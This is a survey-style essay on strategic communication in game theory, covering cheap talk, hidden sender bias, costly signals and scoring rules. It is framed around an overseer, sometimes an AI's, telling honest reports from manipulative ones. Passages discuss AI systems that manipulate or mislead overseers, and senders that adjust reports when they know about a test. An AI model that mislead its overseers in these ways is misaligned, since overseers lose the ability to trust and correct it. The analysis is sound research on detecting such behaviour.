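# Telling honest reports from manipulative ones when the reporter's payoffs are hidden

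## What it means for a report to inform or to manipulate

Strategic communication is a branch of game theory that studies advice from interested parties. The sender knows something and reports on it, and the overseer (economists say "receiver") acts on the report. The sender may be a stockbroker recommending a share, a division manager who wants money from headquarters or, in some recent work, an AI system that knows more about its task than the people who rely on it. The sender's bias is the gap between the decision it wants and the one that is best for the overseer. The bias comes from what the sender gains or loses from each decision. Only the sender knows these private payoffs, or stakes.

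An overseer in this position has reason to ask both whether a report is true and why the sender made it. Evidence that settles whether the report is true may not show the sender's reason for making it.

### Honest, informative and manipulative reports

An honest report states what the sender believes, whether or not it is true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish honesty from truthfulness in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a paper on training AI systems to report what they know. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual state of the world. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the speaker's own model of the world, given what the speaker has observed. In their example, a system reads weather measurements and has to say whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. Its best guess is honest even if it is wrong.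 A true statement can also be dishonest, as when a sender calls a project good while believing it is bad, and the project turns out to be good.

An informative report changes what a rational overseer should believe about the facts, whether or not the report is sincere. If every referee inflates letters of recommendation by the same amount, readers discount the letters and learn as much as they would from accurate ones. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models lying and deception separately. It defines a lie as the distance between the report and the message that the shared language prescribes for the facts, and deception as the distance between the belief the report produces and the belief the sender holds. Suppose sellers habitually add ten points to a quality score and buyers subtract ten. A seller who reports 80 for an item worth 70 has lied, but deceives nobody because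 buyers still conclude that it is worth 70. If a newcomer truthfully reports 70 for the same item, the buyer wrongly concludes that it is worth 60.

A report is manipulative if the sender chose it to bring about a decision that the sender wants and a fully informed overseer would reject. It can consist entirely of true statements. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, use that word for misleading people without saying anything false. In their examples, a furniture maker says "thank you" when a friend admires a shop-bought desk in his office, as if he had made it, and a bridge player mentions reaching the finals of a world pairs championship but leaves out that a tenth of the pairs get there. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that paltering does more harm in total than lying, because there are only a few ways to lie about a given fact but many ways to palter about it, and because a palterer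 can always plead a misunderstanding. This is a conjecture, and they admit that the harm would be hard to tally. Their point that paltering is hard to prove is better supported, since a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the bridge player's sentence.

Others define manipulation differently. The accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* fall roughly into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Some of these accounts count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, though neither need leave anyone with a false belief. The definition above excludes them because it concerns reports about facts. For AI systems, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds no consensus definition and arranges the candidates along four axes: whether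 the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts on that incentive in a planned way, whether the people are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them. The definition above includes all four. The reporter's private payoffs create the incentive and make the influence covert, "chosen to bring about" expresses the intent, and the harm is a decision that an informed overseer would have refused.

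Intent is hard to test because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the formal tests tend to require access to a system's goals and its model of the world, which an outsider lacks. Under the harm clause, a sender that cares only for itself has not manipulated anyone if it talks the overseer into a decision that full information would have supported anyway.

### One project, two kinds of sender

A project is equally likely to be good or bad, and only the sender knows which. The overseer approves it if the probability of "good" is at least 0.75, which is sensible if a good project earns one unit and a bad one loses three. Without a report, the overseer refuses because the probability is only 0.5.

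Senders differ in type, meaning their private characteristics, here their payoffs. An aligned sender wants what the overseer wants and tells the truth. A biased sender gains from every approval and always says "good". The overseer knows that one sender in five is biased, but not which ones. Over 1,000 projects, each with its own sender, the reports are as follows:

| Sender | Good project | Bad project |
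|---|---|---|
| Aligned (800) | 400 say "good" | 400 say "bad" |
| Biased (200) | 100 say "good" | 100 say "good" |

The overseer hears "good" 600 times, and 500 of those projects are good. Its posterior, the probability it gives that a project is good after hearing the report, is therefore 500/600, or about 0.83, and it approves. For any biased share b, the posterior is 1/(1 + b), which here is 1/1.2. Of the 600 reports, 200 come from biased senders, who use the same word as the honest ones, so the probability that the sender is biased has risen from one fifth to one third.

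These strategies form an equilibrium because no party gains by changing its own strategy and the overseer's beliefs follow from the senders' strategies. An aligned sender gets the right decision by telling the truth. A biased sender gets approval by saying "good" and would lose it by saying "bad". Given how each type of sender reports, the overseer does best to approve on "good" and refuse on "bad".

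Senders pool when different types send the same message, and separate when they send different ones. In the example, they pool on good projects and separate on bad ones, where only aligned senders say "bad". No word identifies biased senders in the same way, because if they alone used some phrase, and the overseer refused whenever it heard that phrase, they would say "good" instead. Messages with no direct effect on the sender's payoff therefore cannot fully separate the two types as long as "good" wins approval.

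When the share of biased senders, b, exceeds one third, the posterior 1/(1 + b) falls below 0.75 and the overseer stops approving projects, whatever the report. With half the senders biased, a report of "good" still raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.67, so it is informative, but it no longer changes the decision. The overseer approves none of the 500 good projects, including those that aligned senders described correctly.

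Below the threshold, the overseer tolerates some manipulation because it still does better by listening to reports than by ignoring them. When one fifth of senders are biased, it earns 500 units on good projects and loses 300 on the 100 bad ones, a net gain of 200. It would earn nothing without reports and 500 if every sender were aligned.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) analyses almost the same game and defines three terms that apply to it. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the true state. It is deceptive if another available message would have left the overseer's beliefs closer to the truth, and damaging if another message would have led to a better decision for the overseer. Calling a bad project "good" is a lie, and it is also deceptive and damaging because "bad" would have made the overseer certain of the truth and led them to refuse the project. When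 an aligned sender reports a good project, the overseer's belief that it is good is 0.83 rather than 1. No available message would have brought that belief closer to 1, so by Sobel's definition this sender deceives nobody. No sender can deceive an overseer who ignores all messages, but ignoring them lowers the overseer's payoff in this example.

Sobel also shows that damaging messages can survive in equilibrium even when the receiver is rational and knows all about them. In the example, the overseer is right on average when it moves to 0.83 after hearing "good", but it is wrong about each of the 100 bad projects that biased senders praise. In this sense a manipulative report can still carry information, because a false "good" is the same message that the overseer has reason to believe over all 600 cases.

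### Why a check on truth is not a check on motive

Suppose an inspector visits every project after the reports are in. The inspector finds 100 false reports, all from biased senders, but doesn't detect the other 100 biased senders, because their projects happened to be good and their reports were true. Inspection confirms 500 reports of "good", and biased senders made 100 of them. That is one fifth, the same as their share of all senders, so in this example a confirmed report is no evidence about the sender's motive. By the definition above, those 100 reports are not manipulative, even though their senders would also have reported "good" if the projects had been bad.

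A false report is better evidence, but only because honest senders in the example never make mistakes. Suppose instead that a population has no biased senders, but its aligned senders mistake one bad project in five for a good one. Over 1,000 projects they report "good" 600 times and are wrong 100 times. The inspector's totals match the earlier ones, although nobody has manipulated anybody. The overseer should hold the same posterior, 0.83, and make the same decisions. The remedy should differ, because better training or instruments might help a sender who errs but would not change the reports of one who gains from the error.

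### What holds the sender to its word

Theories of communication differ mainly in the constraints they place on the sender. The project example is cheap talk, in which messages cost nothing to send, bind nobody, and cannot be checked. In the founding model, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), the receiver knows the sender's bias, but the sender still reveals only the range in which the truth lies. In costly signaling, the cost of a message depends on the facts or on the sender's type. A warranty costs the maker of a reliable machine little and the maker of a bad one a great deal, so offering one can distinguish the two makers when a promise could not. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) distinguishes cheap talk from models in which senders may withhold information but cannot lie. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a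 rule for what it will reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) makes the key assumption that the sender cannot distort or conceal the result once it is in. A biased sender with this power would choose a test that passes every good project and one bad project in three. The sender never lies, but a project that passes has a probability of exactly 0.75 of being good, and the overseer approves two thirds of all projects.

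### What the overseer might observe

An overseer's ability to tell honest reports from manipulative ones depends on whether it sees one message, many messages, later outcomes, or the sender's behaviour across varied situations.

From one message, the overseer in the example can infer that a sender who reports "good" is biased with probability one third, and that a sender who reports "bad" is not biased. It can infer this only because it knew before receiving the message that a fifth of senders are biased.

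An overseer can learn more from many messages by the same sender than from one. An aligned sender has a one in 32 chance of seeing five good projects in a row, whereas a biased sender always reports "good". After five such reports, the probability of bias is about 0.89. This assumes that the biased sender ignores its record. A sender that expected the overseer to count its reports would occasionally say "bad" about projects it cared little about.

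A different problem arises when many senders each send a single message. If 60% of reports are "good" and the overseer is sure that only half of all projects are, it can work out that a fifth of the senders are biased, though not which ones. If it is unsure how many projects are good, it cannot work out even the share of biased senders, because honest senders would produce the same reports if 60% of projects were good. Economists say that a motive is identified when no other motive would have produced the same data. Here the senders' motives are not identified, and more reports of the same kind would not change that.

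Later outcomes rule out that particular confusion. If one "good" project in six fails, the senders were not all truthful, though they may all have been honest and some of them mistaken. The overseer learns how approved projects turn out but seldom learns how refused ones would have, so a sender who gains from refusals can call good projects bad and leave little evidence.

The remaining possibility is to watch the sender in cases where its motive would change its report. An aligned sender reports according to the facts and a biased one according to its stakes, so the overseer learns most when the two diverge, as when a project is bad but its approval would benefit the sender, or good but its refusal would. The variety of cases matters more than their number. Both types in the example say "good" about good projects, so an overseer who saw a sender only on good projects could watch a thousand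 of them without learning anything about its type. Friedl and colleagues generalise this to trained systems, defining a set of situations as ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both goals in every situation. The overseer needs a situation outside that set to tell the goals apart, but it may not know where to look for one because it cannot see the sender's stakes.

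## A single costless report from a sender whose bias is unknown

Economists first worked out how much a single costless report can convey when the overseer knows the sender's bias. This benchmark shows how much information a conflict of interest alone removes, when the sender's motives are not in doubt.

### Crawford and Sobel's benchmark: a known bias

In the textbook version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the state θ, such as the right budget for a project in millions, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The sender observes θ and sends a message, and the overseer then picks a decision a. The overseer loses (a − θ)² and the sender loses (a − θ − b)², so the overseer wants the decision to equal θ and the sender wants it higher by b. Both know b.

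Exact honesty is not an equilibrium. If the overseer believed every figure, a sender with b = 0.1 and a state of 0.5 would report 0.6. If the overseer subtracted 0.1 from every figure, the same sender would report 0.7. But reporting only a range can be an equilibrium, because the sender could exaggerate only by moving up a whole interval, which would push the decision further than it wants. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct and they give a sound proof.

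The lengths of the intervals follow from the sender's incentives at the boundaries. Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. An overseer who hears that the state lies in some interval chooses the midpoint. A sender whose state falls exactly on the boundary t₁ must be indifferent between the decisions on either side, because otherwise senders just next to it would switch messages. Its ideal decision, t₁ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

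t₁ + b = ½ [(t₀ + t₁)/2 + (t₁ + t₂)/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b

The same holds at every boundary, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Reports are most precise at the bottom of the scale, where they run against the sender's interest.

With a bias of b = 0.1, two intervals must have lengths x and x + 0.4 that add up to 1, so x is 0.3. The sender reports either "0 to 0.3" or "0.3 to 1", and the overseer chooses 0.15 or 0.65. At the boundary the sender wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. A third interval does not fit, since x + (x + 0.4) + (x + 0.8) = 1 would make x negative. In general, N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, so once the bias reaches 0.25, not even two intervals fit and the overseer learns nothing. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) computes maximums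 of seven intervals for a bias of 0.01, four for 0.04, three for 0.08 and two for 0.12, and compares language models against them. The models revealed far more than these maximums would allow.

These are upper limits. There is always also an equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the overseer ignores the report, and theorists focus on the most informative one largely by convention.

The overseer chooses 0.15 in 30% of cases and 0.65 in the other 70%, so its average choice is 0.5, the same as the average state. The sender's bias therefore does not raise the overseer's choice on average, and the lost detail leaves both parties worse off. The overseer's mean squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it had no report and zero if it knew the state. The sender's expected loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if the sender could commit to telling the exact truth.

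Individual decisions can still favour the sender at the overseer's expense. When the state lies between 0.3 and 0.4, the sender reports the upper interval and gets a decision of 0.65, although an overseer who knew the state would prefer 0.15. This happens in one case in ten, and the overseer cannot tell which, as with the false reports of "good" in the project example.

### A bias that only the sender knows

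Several models keep this structure but hide the bias b from the overseer, who knows only how likely each bias is. The sender knows both the state and its own bias. *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication* (Miura and Yamashita, 2018) places three earlier works in this group: *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* by Morgan and Stocken (2003), the work of Dimitrakas and Sarafidis on advisers with unknown motives, and *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* by Madarasz and Li (2008). In all of them the distribution of biases is common knowledge, meaning both parties know it, know that the other knows it, and so on.

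Because the overseer cannot see the bias, every type of sender chooses from the same set of decisions. Suppose an equilibrium has two messages, "low" and "high", and let m be the midpoint between the decisions they lead to. A sender with bias b prefers "high" when the state θ is above m − b, so senders with a larger b start saying "high" at lower states.

This works for two possible biases or for a whole continuum. If every type's switching point lies between 0 and 1, the average switching point c solves

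c = ½ − 2μ + v(1 − 2c) / [2c(1 − c)]

where μ is the mean of the possible biases and v their variance. With a known bias of 0.1 the variance is zero, and the equation returns the boundary of 0.3. If the bias is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, c is 0.303 and the overseer chooses 0.157 or 0.649. Its mean squared error is 0.032, hardly worse than the 0.031 it would have if it knew that every sender had a bias of exactly 0.1. An unbiased sender says "high" above 0.40 and the most biased one above 0.20, so in between the same facts can produce either word.

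With more messages, a message may reveal the sender's type. Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), in *Communicating Bias*, describe equilibria with three messages in which only the less biased of two types ever sends the lowest one, and only when the state is very low. The more biased type always prefers the middle message to the lowest, so a receiver who gets the lowest message can tell that the sender is the less biased type.

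Morgan and Stocken study a sharper contrast between types, in which investors read a report by a stock analyst whose incentives may or may not match theirs. They find that any doubt about incentives rules out full revelation, and that coarse rating categories like those brokerages use arise in equilibrium. They also find that, under certain conditions, analysts with aligned incentives can credibly convey bad news but never good news.

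A simple case in the uniform model shows where the asymmetry comes from. Let a share p of analysts have a bias of 1 or more, so that they always want the highest decision on offer, and let the rest have no bias. The aligned analysts state the exact value up to some ceiling c and say only "buy" above it. The biased ones say "buy" whatever the value. An aligned analyst at the ceiling has to be indifferent between stating c and saying "buy", so the overseer's decision after "buy" must itself equal c. That decision is the average value among all the stocks that either type calls a "buy":

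c = [(1 − p)(1 − c²)/2 + p/2] / [(1 − p)(1 − c) + p]

The solution is c = 1/(1 + √p). If a quarter of analysts are biased, the ceiling is 0.67, and an aligned analyst who knows that a stock is worth 0.9 cannot get a decision above that. If one analyst in a hundred is biased, the ceiling is still only 0.91. The overseer can believe every figure below the ceiling, because a biased analyst would never report one that low.

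### When hiding the bias improves the advice

In many of the scenarios Madarasz and Li study, both the overseer and the sender do better when the sender can at most talk about its bias than when a rule forces the sender to disclose it. Hiding the bias makes the more biased type's communication more precise, and may do the same for the less biased type if the types lean in different directions.

In the uniform model, suppose the sender's bias is 0.1 or 0.2 with equal probability. If the overseer knows the bias, a sender with either bias can credibly report which of two intervals the state is in. If the overseer does not know the bias, both types of sender use the same two messages, and the overseer chooses about 0.11 after "low" and 0.60 after "high".

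| | Overseer knows the bias | Overseer does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with bias 0.1 says "high" above | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sender with bias 0.2 says "high" above | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Mean squared error with bias 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Mean squared error with bias 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| Average error | 0.046 | 0.044 |

An overseer who knows that the bias is 0.2 discounts "high" to 0.55. Because this response is so low, the sender says "high" for nine tenths of all states, and the word conveys little. When the sender might instead have the smaller bias, the overseer responds with 0.60. For states just above 0.10, that is more than even the strongly biased sender wants, so it says "low" more often and its reports become more informative. The less biased sender's reports become less informative because the overseer now discounts them too heavily. With a known bias and two intervals, the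 overseer's error is 1/48 + b², which rises faster and faster with the bias. The overseer therefore gains more from the strongly biased sender than it loses with the other, and does better overall than if it knew the bias.

The gain here is small, about 4%, and depends on how much large errors reduce the decision maker's payoff. Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarise Madarasz and Li's condition as requiring this payoff to be concave enough, meaning that large errors must reduce it disproportionately more than small ones.

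The effect is much larger when the overseer does not know which way the sender leans. Suppose the bias is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability. An overseer who knew the direction would learn nothing, because a bias of 0.3 either way exceeds the limit of 0.25. Without that knowledge, there is an equilibrium in which the upward-biased sender says "high" above 0.2 and the downward-biased sender says "high" above 0.8. The overseer chooses 0.34 after "low" and 0.66 after "high". The midpoint of these decisions, 0.5, is the ideal decision for the upward-biased sender at a state of 0.2 and for the downward-biased sender at 0.8, so neither gains by using a different threshold. The overseer's error falls from 0.083 to 0.058, and each sender's expected loss falls from 0.173 to 0.090.

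Madarasz and Li report cases in which mandatory disclosure prevents meaningful communication that would otherwise take place. Li (2003), in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, goes further and concludes that when the direction of the sender's bias is unknown, disclosure never benefits either the sender or the decision maker. In that model, the decision maker does better when the two directions of bias are more evenly balanced or the biases are smaller.

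But hiding the bias does not always help, as the stock analysts above show. With a quarter of them extremely biased, the overseer's error is 0.037. If it knew each analyst's type, it could rely completely on the aligned ones and ignore the others, which would reduce its error to 0.021. Secrecy cannot help here because the biased analysts convey nothing about the state whether or not their bias is known, while the aligned ones would be perfectly informative if the overseer could identify them. Hiding the bias helps when it makes the overseer discount a sender's useful information less, but hurts when it prevents the overseer from distinguishing a trustworthy sender from an uninformative one.

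In all these comparisons, disclosure means that the overseer learns the true bias from a source other than the sender. Asking the sender does not work, because a more biased sender can gain by lying. In the example with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the overseer chooses between decisions of 0.05 and 0.55 if the sender admits to 0.2, and between 0.15 and 0.65 if it claims 0.1. The more biased sender cuts its expected loss from 0.101 to 0.066 by claiming 0.1 before it sees the state. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, with a single sender, the overseer cannot solve this problem by rewarding those who admit to a large bias with a more detailed equilibrium. Any reward large enough to make the more biased type admit its bias also tempts the less biased type to claim a large one.

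Two senders who compete for the job can reveal their biases. In one example by the same authors, each sender's bias is either 1/6 or 1/5, and both state their bias before the overseer hires one of them. If the statements match, the overseer picks at random and listens to the advice. If they differ, it hires the sender who claims the smaller bias but ignores what that sender then reports, so it learns nothing about the state. Truthful statements are an equilibrium if the probability of the larger bias is between 0.61 and 0.81. If the overseer can commit to hiring at random in set proportions, it can avoid having to ignore the report. In a further example, it then does better than in any equilibrium without statements about bias.

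The results also depend on messages being cheap talk. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), the expert may have evidence that the decision maker can verify, or may have none. If the decision maker knows that the expert leans upward, it takes silence as a sign that the expert is hiding a low state. The decision is then too low when the expert has no evidence. Disclosing a small conflict of interest can therefore hurt the decision maker here too, though for a different reason. In *Advisors with hidden motives*, Onuchic (2025) finds that forcing an advisor to reveal its motives may lead it to disclose more or less evidence about an object to a potential buyer, depending on the curvature of the buyer's demand.

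All of this assumes that the overseer discounts the report correctly given what it knows. Experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest can test whether people do this.

### Senders who do not care about the facts

The senders discussed so far, apart from the extreme analysts, want a higher decision when the state is higher. Many real senders do not care about the state. A broker who earns a fee on each trade, for example, gains whether or not the trade suits the client. Economists say a sender has transparent motives when the sender's payoff depends only on the decision and the overseer knows that payoff exactly.

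A sender whose bias is unknown can still communicate if it is indifferent between the decisions its messages lead to. A department head who wants money for two projects, and values a pound spent on either equally, can credibly say which project deserves more if the total is fixed. *Robust Communication* (Barton, 2022) traces this idea to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, who showed in 2010 that an informative equilibrium always exists in a class of models where the state has several dimensions. The sender reports which side of a dividing line the state is on. If the sender prefers one of the two resulting decisions, rotating the line half a turn reverses that preference, so the sender must be indifferent at some angle in between. Lipnowski and Ravid later extended the analysis to general state spaces.

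Communication is fragile if it depends on the sender being exactly indifferent. Suppose the department head privately values a pound on the second project at x times a pound on the first, where x is drawn from a continuous distribution of values very close to 1. A head with x slightly above 1 always recommends the second project, and one with x slightly below 1 always recommends the first. Only a head with x exactly equal to 1 would base the recommendation on the facts, and the probability of that is zero. The recommendation therefore reveals the head's preference and nothing about the projects.

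*Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) credits Diehl and Kuzmics (2021) with proving that no influential equilibrium in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's setting survives this kind of doubt. Barton extends the result to games with finitely many states and actions. The proofs assume that the overseer's beliefs are spread over a continuum of preferences. If the overseer assigns a large enough probability to one exact preference, communication can survive. When x is close to 1, the sender also gains very little from ignoring the facts, so a sender who disregards such small gains might keep reporting informatively.

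This is consistent with the case for hiding a bias. In the uniform model, a sender's preference between "low" and "high" changes with the state, so each type has its own switching point, and a little private variation only shifts those points. Under transparent motives, the sender's preference doesn't depend on the state, so even the smallest private taste determines which report the sender makes.

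So a slight concern for the facts might be enough to restore communication. Steg and colleagues describe a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, one of which is right. Each is equally likely to be right, and the lawmaker adopts a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker adopts the second reform, 1 if she adopts the first and 0 if she keeps the status quo, whichever reform is right.

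In one equilibrium, the think tank recommends the second reform whenever that reform is right, and a third of the time when the first is right. A recommendation of the second reform is then correct with probability exactly 0.75, and the lawmaker adopts it half the time and otherwise does nothing. A recommendation of the first reform is always correct, and the lawmaker follows it. The think tank gets an expected payoff of 1 from either recommendation.

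The message stays informative if the think tank has small private tastes and also slightly prefers the right reform. With the lawmaker's odds adjusted a little, the think tank's private tastes decide what it recommends when the first reform is right, but it strictly prefers to recommend the second when the second is right. Steg and colleagues show that in games with two states, some equilibrium that is best for the sender always survives a range of nearby preferences in this way, although only equilibria equivalent to babbling survive every nearby preference.

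Barton finds that communication depends on which kind of concern the sender has, as well as whether the sender has any. Sympathy for the overseer preserves communication when the sender pushes for extreme quantities, like a broker who wants the client to buy or sell a lot. Sympathy can hinder communication when an insurance broker steers a customer towards more expensive policies with wider cover. An aversion to lying protects only a few simple patterns of communication.

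Another weak point is the assumption that both parties agree on how likely each bias is. Miura and Yamashita relax it in a model where everyone knows that the bias is close to zero, but the parties may differ in what they believe about it and about each other's beliefs. For example, a referee who expects the employer to discount praise writes "extremely good" instead of "very good", and an employer who does not expect the exaggeration takes the words literally. For any margin around zero, however small, the researchers construct beliefs under which every decision is possible in every state, even though the parties would communicate perfectly if they commonly believed that the bias was zero. Miura and Yamashita do not show how often this happens, and they find that the damage stays limited if only one side misjudges the other.

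### Deciding well and recognising the sender

How well the overseer decides is a separate question from how well it can tell which sender it faces. Even when the overseer knows that the bias is 0.1, its average squared error is 0.031. In the example with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it decides slightly better than it would if it knew the bias, yet it learns very little about which sender it faces. The probability that the sender has the larger bias rises from 0.50 to 0.53 after "high" and falls to 0.38 after "low". The department head's recommendation, by contrast, reveals the sender's taste but is useless for the decision.

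The overall average also hides errors that depend on the sender. When the bias is +0.3 or −0.3, the overseer's average decision matches the average state, but its decisions average 0.596 with upward-biased senders and 0.404 with downward-biased ones. A "high" report is some evidence of the sender's bias, because four out of five senders who say "high" are biased upward. The overseer already allowed for this when it chose 0.66, so it has no reason to change its decision.

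A better clue about the sender's bias can reduce the overseer's error if the sender doesn't expect it, but increase the error if the sender does. Suppose the overseer secretly acquires a perfect test of the bias and applies it after hearing the report. After "high" it would choose 0.6 if the sender leans upward and 0.9 if the sender leans downward, and its error would fall from 0.058 to 0.043. If the sender knows about the test in advance, the game becomes one with a known bias of 0.3, which has no informative equilibrium, and the error rises to 0.083, the same as with no report.

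## Reports that are costly to falsify or rewarded for accuracy

Cheap talk conveys little or nothing when the sender's bias is large, but in some settings the sender also loses something by lying. Sometimes the loss is the effort of falsifying the report, as when a manager spends weeks doctoring the accounts. Sometimes the overseer creates the loss by paying the sender according to how accurate the report turns out to be. Whether the loss is large enough to deter lying depends on what the sender stands to gain, which the overseer may not know.

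### How a cost separates senders

Suppose a sender can back a project by promising to pay the overseer 10 units if it fails. Good projects fail 5% of the time and bad ones 60%, so the promise costs an average of 0.5 units for a good project and 6 for a bad one. If approval is worth 4 units to every sender, only senders with good projects make the promise. A signal separates senders when it costs less than the gain for those with good news and more than the gain for those with bad news.

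The overseer can see the promise but not how much the sender gains from approval. A sender who gains 8 units would make the promise even for a bad project, because it would cost only 6. Doubling the promised sum to 20 units raises that cost to 12 and deters this sender, so the overseer doesn't need to know each sender's stake if it knows an upper limit on all of them. The larger sum also doubles the cost for a good project, to 1 unit. A sender who gains nothing from approval would not have paid even the original 0.5, so costly signals are least useful to disinterested senders.

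### Inflated claims that the overseer can decode

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. A sender who claims the state is m when it is θ loses c(m − θ)², in addition to any loss from the decision. This cost may represent the risk of a penalty after an audit, the effort of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. Both parties know the bias b and the cost parameter c.

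A very small lie costs almost nothing, so senders exaggerate and the overseer marks every claim down. As with the sellers who habitually add ten points to a quality score, a sender who told the exact truth would be underrated. In equilibrium the gain from passing for a slightly higher state, 2b per unit, equals the extra cost of the larger claim, which gives

(m − θ) · dm/dθ = b/c

If a sender at state 0 claims 0, the solution is θ = m − (b/c)(1 − e^(−cm/b)). The exaggeration grows from zero and soon levels off near b/c. With a bias of b = 0.1 and c = 1, a sender at 0.5 claims 0.6, and the overseer correctly chooses 0.5. The sender loses 0.02 in total, half from the decision and half from the lie. If it had claimed 0.5, the overseer would have inferred 0.4 and the sender would have lost 0.04.

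No claim can exceed 1, so senders with high states cannot keep inflating their claims. In this example, all senders with states above 0.86 claim 1, and the overseer responds with 0.93. The overseer's mean squared error is 0.0002, compared with 0.031 under cheap talk and 0.01 if the overseer lets the sender decide. Dessein showed in 2002 that letting the sender decide beats cheap talk in this model whenever cheap talk can convey anything. Kartik calculates that once c is at least a quarter, the overseer does better by relying on the sender's claims than by letting the sender decide, whatever the bias.

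With a bias of 0.3, cheap talk conveys no information, but even a small penalty for misreporting (any c above 0.05) restores some. A chance that the overseer is credulous has a similar effect, because a large exaggeration might then push the decision further than the sender wants.

This decoding requires the overseer to know b/c. A claim of 0.6 means a state of 0.50 if the ratio is 0.1, but 0.41 if everyone knows it is 0.2. If senders differ in this ratio and only they know it, the same claim can come from different states.

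### Senders who differ in their willingness to game the measure

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses senders who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push that action up. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* treats gaming ability as covering skill at manipulation, a larger private gain and a greater willingness to cheat. When gaming ability represents private gain, it is the same thing as a hidden stake.

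The overseer wants to know the natural action but sees only one number, which depends on both characteristics. For example, a high exam mark may come from a strong student who prepared little or a weaker one who drilled past papers.

A linear version of the model shows how much this matters. Let q be the natural action and g the gaming ability, and let a report of x cost the sender (x − q)²/2g. The overseer raises its estimate of q by β for each extra unit of x, and the sender values each unit of that estimate at s, the stakes. The sender then reports

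x = q + gsβ

Suppose q and g are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and the overseer's best estimate of q is a linear function of x with slope β. Then β must satisfy β = 1/(1 + s²β²). When the stakes s are zero, β is 1 and the report equals the natural action. At s = 2, β is 0.5, and at s = 10 it is 0.2. The natural action accounts for a share β of the variance in reports, so at s = 10 four fifths of the variance comes from gaming.

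Frankel and Kartik find the same pattern more generally: as stakes rise, reports reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. An overseer would learn more from high-stakes reports about which senders have a strong motive to manipulate, but less about the facts. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing reports to additional observers can make them less informative for existing observers, because a new audience gives senders another reason to game the measure.

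The overseer can help remedy this by committing in advance to react less than the report seems to deserve. At s = 2, the overseer's mean squared error is 0.50 if it reacts with the equilibrium slope of 0.5. If it can commit to a slope of 0.42, senders exaggerate less and the error falls to 0.46. The commitment has to be firm, because once the reports are in, the overseer would do better with a slope of 0.59, and senders who expected that would go back to exaggerating more.

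Gaming makes reports less informative when reporters differ in their ability to game and the overseer cannot see those differences. Easy gaming alone need not have this effect. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, model workers who can buy AI output that employers cannot distinguish from the workers' own. Everyone pays the same price and uses the output equally well. In the equilibrium they study, if workers can buy but not resell, less able workers submit purchased output, yet employers still infer each worker's ability correctly. More able workers have to submit more to distinguish themselves, and the most able work harder than before unless AI output is very cheap. Employers in actual labour markets may infer ability less accurately. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite an estimate by Cui and colleagues (2025) that the link between cover letter quality and employer callbacks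 fell by half after an AI writing tool became available.

### Paying for accuracy

If a forecaster earns a bonus for accuracy, lying reduces that bonus. A scoring rule sets the payment for each combination of forecast and outcome. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) explains that under a strictly proper scoring rule, an expert maximises her expected payoff only by reporting her true opinion, provided she values every extra unit of score equally.

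The quadratic rule has this property. Let p be the probability of rain that the forecaster believes and r the one she reports. She receives 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it stays dry. Her expected payment is

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is smallest when r = p. If she believes 0.5 and reports 0.6, she expects to lose 0.01 compared with reporting 0.5.

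Now give the forecaster an outside gain of k times her report, perhaps because she sells umbrellas. She chooses r to maximise −(r − p)² + kr. The slope of this expression is −2(r − p) + k, which is zero at

r = p + k/2

With k = 0.2 and a belief of 0.5, she reports 0.6, losing 0.01 in score but gaining 0.02 from outside it. An overseer who knows k can subtract k/2 to recover her belief. This still works if her outside gain depends on the corrected estimate, because subtracting a constant does not change how much she gains by raising her report. The correction fails only at the top of the scale, where every forecaster with a belief of 0.9 or more reports 1. Once k reaches 2, all forecasters report 1.

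An overseer who does not know k cannot make the correction. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. A report of 0.6 may come from a disinterested forecaster who believes 0.6 or from an interested one who believes 0.4. If the overseer subtracts the average shift of 0.1, its estimate of 0.5 is too low for the first and too high for the second. Seeing whether it rained hardly helps, since rain is quite possible under both beliefs.

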